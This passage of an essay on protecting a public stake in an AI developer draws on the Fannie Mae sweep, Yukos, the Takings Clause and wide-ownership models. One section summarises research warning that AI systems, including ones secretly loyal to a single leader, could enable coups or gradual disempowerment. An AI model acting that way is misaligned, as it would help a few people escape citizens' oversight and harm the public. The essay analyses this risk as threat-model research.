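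The US Treasury agreed to provide up to $100 billion each to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and later raised the limit. In return it received preferred shares with a 10% dividend and warrants to buy 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares at a thousandth of a cent a share. The Treasury can use the warrants until September 2028. If it does, someone who now owns 10% of a company's ordinary shares will own about 2%.

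At first the companies lost so much that they drew money from the Treasury to pay the dividend they owed it. On 17 August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10% dividend with a payment of each company's entire net worth above a small reserve. Under this "net worth sweep", the companies would never again borrow to pay a dividend, but private shareholders would receive nothing, however profitable the companies became.

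The companies became very profitable. According to the July 2026 appeals court decision in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (FindLaw), they paid the Treasury $130 billion in 2013, when the old dividend would have been $19 billion. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms, although the shareholders still had all their shares.

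The government had a serious argument, because it had rescued companies whose shareholders might otherwise have lost everything, and taxpayers had carried the risk. But two weeks before announcing the sweep, officials received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits had exceeded the dividend. Shareholders argued that the government had acted just as the companies were recovering.

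In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the US Supreme Court refused to undo the sweep. The 2008 rescue law let the FHFA act in its own interests, and therefore the public's, even when this hurt the companies. It also barred courts from restraining the FHFA's work as conservator.

Shareholders had more success with a claim for damages, arguing that the FHFA had broken the implied duty of good faith in the contract between a company and its shareholders. The first jury couldn't agree, but in 2023 a second awarded $612.4 million, or $812 million with interest. The appeals court upheld the award in July 2026, reasoning that *Collins* had barred orders to stop the sweep but not damages for it.

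The award was about half a cent for every extra dollar the Treasury received. The trial judge thought future dividends too uncertain to count, so the shareholders relied on the $1.6 billion fall in the value of the shares on the day of the announcement. The shares were already cheap, probably because many investors doubted they would ever receive a dividend. If officials redirected an AI developer's profits before investors expected a windfall, the public's compensation could be similarly small.

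The judges also pointed out that a future investor couldn't call a second sweep unprecedented. The public would acquire its AI shares knowing what happened in 2012, so it shouldn't rely on an unwritten duty of good faith. A written ban on sweeps would help, although the 2008 law let the conservator cancel burdensome contracts.

The court held that the right to sue passed to whoever bought the shares, so citizens who sell in a panic after an official act may also lose any compensation for it.

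The government still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after 18 years. *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026) reports no sign, as of October 2026, that it would loosen its control soon. *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) links the failure of the latest attempt to privatize them to President Trump and FHFA director Bill Pulte.

### How Russia ruined Yukos

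By 2003 Yukos, which had diluted its minority shareholders in 1999, was Russia's largest oil company, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had become a critic of President Vladimir Putin. The Russian state then imposed billions of dollars in fines for alleged unpaid taxes and drove the company into bankruptcy by 2006, as OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) recounts. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main oil producer to an unknown company, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos shareholders kept their shares until the company closed, but the shares became worthless.

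The majority shareholders owned their shares through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, so they could bring a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated them and awarded them just over $50 billion, which the law firm BCLP calls the largest sum in the history of such cases.

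Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for a decade, until the Supreme Court rejected its final appeal in October 2025 (AP, 2025). By March 2026 the award had grown to more than $66 billion, and an English court had allowed the shareholders to enforce it in England, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (2026). They can now pursue Russian state property there, but much of what a state owns abroad, such as its embassies, is immune from seizure.

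Russians who owned Yukos shares directly couldn't use a treaty for foreign investors. They had to rely on the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2014 ordered Russia to pay all the company's shareholders about €1.9 billion. In 2017 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that Russia didn't have to pay.

Yukos's economic power didn't protect it from the Russian state. The founders of an AI developer could face the same danger from their own government, which gives them a selfish reason to want courts that protect the public's shares as well as their own.

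### What does the US Constitution promise?

The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains that the Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The same rule binds the states. The clause covers more than land: Justia's *Just Compensation* describes a case in which the Supreme Court applied it to a raisin farmer's crop, and Annenberg Classroom notes that the Court extended it to intangible financial interests in 1960. If Congress transferred the public's shares in a developer to the Treasury, the people who held them would have a strong claim to compensation.

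That owner would normally receive the market value on the day of the taking. As with appraisal after a squeeze-out, this could be far too little if insiders knew of a coming breakthrough.

The clause also protects only private property. If the Treasury held the shares in a federal fund, Congress could sell them or spend the money without owing citizens anything. A private trust, or citizens who owned shares directly, could demand compensation if Congress took their shares. This is an argument against having the Treasury hold the public's shares, as the Sanders bill would.

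Official acts that reduce the value of shares without taking them are harder to challenge. Two shareholders argued that the sweep was an unlawful taking of more than $133 billion, a figure given in a decision on FindLaw. Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected their claim in August 2025. The court followed the Federal Circuit's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. US* (2022), which reasoned that Fannie and Freddie could no longer exclude the government from their net worth once the conservator took over. An earlier law had weakened the shareholders' property right before officials redirected the money.

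Legal protection for issued shares depends on judges who will rule against the government and a government that will obey them. In 1933 Congress cancelled clauses that promised bondholders payment in gold or its equivalent, and the next year the government cut the dollar's value in gold by about 40%. President Franklin Roosevelt prepared a speech announcing that he wouldn't comply if the Supreme Court ruled against him. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Court held that Congress couldn't break the promise in the government's own bonds, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had proved no loss. Roosevelt never had to give the speech, and later that year Congress barred further suits.

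### Would AI remove the reasons to respect ownership?

Roosevelt still needed voters, and his government needed investors to buy its bonds. Several recent writers fear that advanced AI could free governments and companies from needs like these. Applied to shareholders, their argument runs as follows:

1. Owners' rights last mainly because rulers and powerful firms need investment, labour and consent, and people withhold these when property becomes unsafe.
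2. Advanced AI could greatly reduce each of those needs.
3. Law, habit and moral belief wouldn't be strong enough to protect owners without them.
4. Owners' rights would therefore become less secure, especially for people who had nothing else to offer.

Good historical evidence supports the first premise. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying London's bankers and damaged the Crown's credit. After 1688 Parliament gained control over royal finances, lenders trusted the government more, and it could borrow far more for its wars. The government's need for money gave it a reason to respect creditors.

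*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, supports the second premise. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, a state could tax AI companies instead of wages and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Nobody would have to plan this, because competition would push companies and governments to replace people step by step. Companies could then use their wealth to change the law, which could further reduce people's influence.

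Some governments that live on oil revenue invest little in their people because they don't need a productive population to tax. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine fear that income from AI would have the same effect. Norway is a counterexample, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

Orders also depend on the consent of the people who carry them out. Officials may refuse to alter a share register, and soldiers may refuse to enforce a seizure. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems could replace the people whose cooperation coups have always needed. They worry particularly about systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful AI.

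These papers describe what could happen. So far, AI hasn't freed any large developer from needing outside help. Anthropic, for example, listed its shares in November 2026 because it needed capital. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so even a government that no longer feared its own citizens might need foreign suppliers.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because property has survived large shifts of power. British landowners dominated Parliament in 1800. Over the next 120 years, industrialists, then male workers and then women won the vote. Landowners paid rising taxes on their land but mostly kept it. One explanation is that the newly powerful also owned property and wanted rules that protected it from one another. The owners of a dominant AI developer might likewise hesitate to cancel the public's shares, in case a rival faction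 cancelled theirs next.

Respecting the public's shares might also cost insiders little relative to their wealth. If a developer's value rose a hundredfold, insiders who owned 90% of it could leave the public its 10% and still be a hundred times richer than before. But the amount they could gain by taking the public's shares would also grow a hundredfold, so this argument works only if very rich people care less about each additional dollar.

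A government can take property from one group of owners without abolishing property in general. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, bought farmland from landlords at fixed prices and sold it to their tenants. Inflation made the payments nearly worthless, so the landlords kept little of their wealth despite being compensated. Russia ruined the oil company Yukos while leaving many other private companies alone.

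A separate class of shares for the public can carry a veto, but lawmakers can cancel that class without touching anyone else's shares. The company could instead issue ordinary shares to the public, identical to those of founders and pension funds, and attach the veto to a single additional share. To take the public's money, lawmakers would then have to name the public openly in the law or hurt powerful investors as well.

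### Does wide ownership deter politicians?

Another defence is to give so many voters a stake that no politician dares to attack it. The economists Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti modelled this idea in *Machiavellian Privatization* (2002). In their model, a right-wing government expects middle-class voters, who decide the election, to choose a left-wing party that would redistribute income. The left's policies would also reduce the value of shares in privatised companies, so the government can win over these voters by giving them enough shares.

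A simplified version shows how many. Suppose redistribution would give a voter an amount t and reduce the value of the voter's shares, s, by a fraction k. The voter opposes it if:

k × s > t

If a voter would gain $1,000 from redistribution that reduces share values by 40%, they need more than $2,500 of shares to lose more than they gain. But one person's decision to keep shares won't change an election, so each voter may prefer to sell or not buy. Biais and Perotti conclude that the government may have to sell the shares below their value and ration them so that enough middle-class voters hold enough shares. Britain gave free bonus shares to people who kept their British Telecom shares for three years after the company's 1984 privatisation.

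The amounts in current AI proposals are small by this standard. A 10% public stake in a $1 trillion developer is worth about $292 per US resident, so a politician could cancel the stake, offer a $300 tax cut, and leave most people slightly better off. If the developer's value rose a hundredfold, each resident's part would be worth $29,200, and a tax cut large enough to replace it would be far more expensive. The deterrent to cancelling the shares therefore grows as the developer succeeds, provided that people haven't sold them.

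Wide ownership also protects the public's shares better than it protects the company. If the government nationalised the whole developer and divided its value equally, each resident would get $2,924 instead of $292. Voters would lose money only if nationalisation destroyed more than 90% of the company's value. Bolivians likewise had reason to accept the loss of their collective shares when the state replaced their old pension with a larger one.

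Small holdings can affect votes more than the formula suggests. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly chose some of about 1,300 likely voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they report that people given assets became roughly four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Direct financial interest didn't explain the effect. Trading seems to have made participants more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

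This is strong evidence that owning assets can change votes, because the assets were assigned at random. But the participants followed prices every week, whereas citizens might forget about shares in a public fund. The election was also about war and peace, not a law to cancel shares. A public fund could copy part of the experiment by sending citizens regular statements of what their stakes are worth.

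Wide ownership protects shares through their owners' votes, but a politically dominant firm or government might no longer need to win elections. Wide ownership is therefore most useful early, when voters can still stop laws that would make later seizure easy, and gives little protection if the firm or government no longer needs voters' consent.

### Holding the shares in several countries

Yukos's majority shareholders got further in their claims against Russia than its Russian shareholders did because they held their shares through foreign companies. A public trust could copy this approach by spreading its trustees and records across several countries.

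Suppose a trust can sell or surrender its shares only if two of its three trustees agree, and each trustee lives in a different country. If there is a 10% chance that a hostile government or company gains control of any one trustee, and the three risks are independent, the chance that it controls at least two is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

With a single trustee it would be 10%. The improvement disappears if one government can threaten all three trustees, for example by arresting their relatives or cutting their banks off from the dollar.

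Having trustees in different countries protects against forced consent, but not against a law that cancels the shares without consent. Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, wherever their owner lives, so a Delaware court has authority over them even if the trustee is in Zurich.

| What the trust places abroad | What it gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
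| Trustees | No single government can easily force a sale | A new law cancels the shares without their consent |
| Copies of the shareholder register | Proof of who owned the shares if someone alters the original | The company's home courts decide which register counts |
| A foreign holding company | Perhaps a claim under an investment treaty | The treaty excludes it, or the award takes decades to collect |
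| A claim on the developer's foreign subsidiaries | Property that a foreign court can seize | The developer moves the valuable assets home |

Treaties offer less protection against the United States than they did against Russia. The United States has no treaty that would let a Swiss or British trust bring such a claim, and many of its treaties let it deny protection to a shell company controlled by its own citizens, which a trust for Americans would closely resemble. Foreign trustees may also make the shares politically vulnerable, because a president could describe the arrangement as foreign control of a strategic American company.

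The most practical protection, shown in the last row of the table, is for the developer to pledge shares in its foreign subsidiaries to the trust, so that a foreign court could transfer them if anyone cancelled the trust's main holding. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion, the trust owns 10%, worth $100 billion, and $60 billion of the developer's assets are abroad. The trust could recover at most $60 billion, and only if other creditors had no better claim.

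If an AI developer's data centres, engineers and models are all in the United States, a foreign court has almost nothing to seize. Even a large data centre abroad might be worth less once seized than its price suggests. The developer can't quickly move the building, but it can delete the models stored there within minutes, and its home government can stop the export of replacement chips.
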